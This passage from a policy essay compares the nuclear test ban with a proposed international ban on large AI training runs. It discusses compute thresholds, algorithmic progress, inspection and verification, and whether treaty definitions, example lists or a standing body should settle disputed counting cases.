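The strongest reason to compare the two bans is that each forbids one form of an activity and permits others that need much the same equipment. A laboratory uses plutonium, chemical explosive and measuring instruments for both subcritical and hydronuclear experiments. A company can use the same chips to train a model and to run one. Finding the equipment is therefore weak evidence of a violation. Small violations are also hard to detect with seismometers or satellites.

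But nuclear physics gives the test ban a boundary, k = 1, that training lacks. The nuclear powers could end their argument over permitted yields by accepting zero. Negotiators of a ban on large training runs would have to agree on a number above zero, which the nuclear powers failed to do.

The number would also lose its meaning over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the higher rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could after two years match one that originally took

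60² × 10²⁴ = 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

which is 400 times the figure at the lower rate. For this reason Finke expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, even one below what developers commonly use today.

Better instruments can also raise the military value of a small nuclear test by letting a laboratory learn more from it, but they can't make a 180-gram explosion destroy a city. Better algorithms, however, might eventually let a permitted training run produce the kind of system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

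Late detection also matters more in AI. A nuclear test is over when foreign seismologists detect it, but detecting it can still help deter the next one. An illegal training run leaves a model that people can copy and use. The most capable open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Daley argues that if inspectors find a run only after someone has copied the model, they have learned about it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

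Klyman and Piliero object to nuclear comparisons more generally. They argue that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but that no similar line separates helpful AI from harmful AI. This argument works better against copying the rules on the spread of nuclear weapons than against learning from the test ban, which also has no clear line between peaceful and military explosions.

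Klyman and Piliero's point that companies build most AI models is harder to answer. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023, and governments built two. The American government could stop its own laboratories from testing nuclear weapons, but enforcing a training ban would mean controlling private companies in many countries. Klyman and Piliero would rather governments agree on how to behave, and they suggest advance notice of large training runs, modeled on a US–Soviet agreement about dangerous maneuvers at sea.

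### What writers on AI agreements take from test-ban history

The test ban has had little influence on proposals for AI agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. Finke surveys treaties on arms and the environment to see how they end. Neither selection includes a nuclear test-ban treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 and note that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, but they do not discuss what counts as a nuclear explosion.

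Wasil and colleagues mainly conclude that agreements need inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union kept a weapons program with more than 50,000 workers secret until defectors exposed it. That case supports inspecting data centers, but it does not help decide which training runs are illegal, because the Soviet program was clearly forbidden and the difficulty was finding it.

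Daley draws more on test-ban history. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a seismologist's calculation.

In the argument about muffling explosions in underground cavities, opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides relied on technical claims, but science could not determine how much risk was acceptable. The dispute over the signal of 22 June 2020 also involves assumptions about cavities, because the estimated yield depends heavily on whether one assumes that China used one.

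Under a training ban, governments would similarly have to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and when better algorithms have made the training limit obsolete. Daley warns that opponents could present impossible demands as engineering requirements, then use any remaining doubt to reject the agreement.

Daley also predicts a vicious circle. A rival might learn from records of chip use how a company trains its models or how fast a country could expand its computing, so governments would restrict what inspectors see. These restrictions would raise doubts and lead domestic critics to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying.

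This is plausible but not inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually let each other's scientists measure yields at their test sites. It helped that the scientists needed only enough data to calculate the yield of an announced explosion, whereas a data center's records could reveal much more.

Daley proposes weakening the circle with monitoring that reveals only whether a run complied and lets the inspected side check what inspectors collected. It is unknown whether this would work against a determined government. Daley also wants experts from several countries to test monitoring methods before negotiations begin. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for the test ban, which is far too slow for AI. Daley's agreement would require the United States and China only to declare large runs and let others monitor them. A ban would give them more reason to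 hide runs, so trust would probably be a bigger problem.

### A definition, a list or a standing body

Governments could settle the six cases by writing a definition into the AI treaty, attaching a list of examples, or leaving the decision to a permanent body. The test ban offers little guidance on which works best, because it does not define an explosion, its best-known list of examples comes from one government, and its decision-making bodies cannot meet until it is in force.

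| Case | Most useful tool | What it should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune of a large old model | Definition | Training before the agreement does not count towards the limit |
| Twelve successive runs | Definition, with a register | Runs count together if they build on the same parameters |
| Continued pre-training of an old model | List of examples | Whether enlarged or half-trained models are old |
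| Reinforcement learning near the limit | Definition | Whether attempts and scoring count, including work at other sites |
| Endless updating | Standing body | How much more training to allow before the next test |
| Small predictive runs | List that a standing body updates | Which experiments are restricted research |

Definitions work best when the dispute is about what to add up. The grouping rules of 1976 and 1990 show that governments can agree on this in detail. But developers can design around fixed wording. If attempts counted only when a company generated them for training, for example, the company could avoid the count by training on answers it had already sold to customers.

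Examples are more useful where a general rule gives strange results in unusual cases. They carry the most weight if all parties adopt them with the treaty, because an interpreter must then treat them as part of the treaty's context. The State Department's unilateral list of permitted activities lacks that authority.

A standing body is necessary for questions whose answers change. Someone must lower the limit as algorithms improve, and perhaps raise it once AI becomes safer. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. An expert council could do this, but governments might disagree with it about which dangers matter most and see its decisions as a threat to their sovereignty. The test ban's main prohibition needs no such adjustments because its limit is zero.

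The body would also need people who understand AI. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving it work beyond policing, since talented researchers may prefer constructive work. They cite a 1946 American report that predicted the same difficulty in recruiting nuclear inspectors.

Under the draft's dispute procedure, a government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the executive council can try to settle the matter. But because the council decides by consensus, it could not rule against the United States or China without that country's agreement. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to obstruct updates to the arrangement's export lists. Even a two-country body can stop working. By January 2023, the New START treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. If the United States and China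 disagreed about the twelve successive runs, the council would probably deadlock and leave them only the treaty's text to argue from, which is a good reason to put the counting rules in that text.
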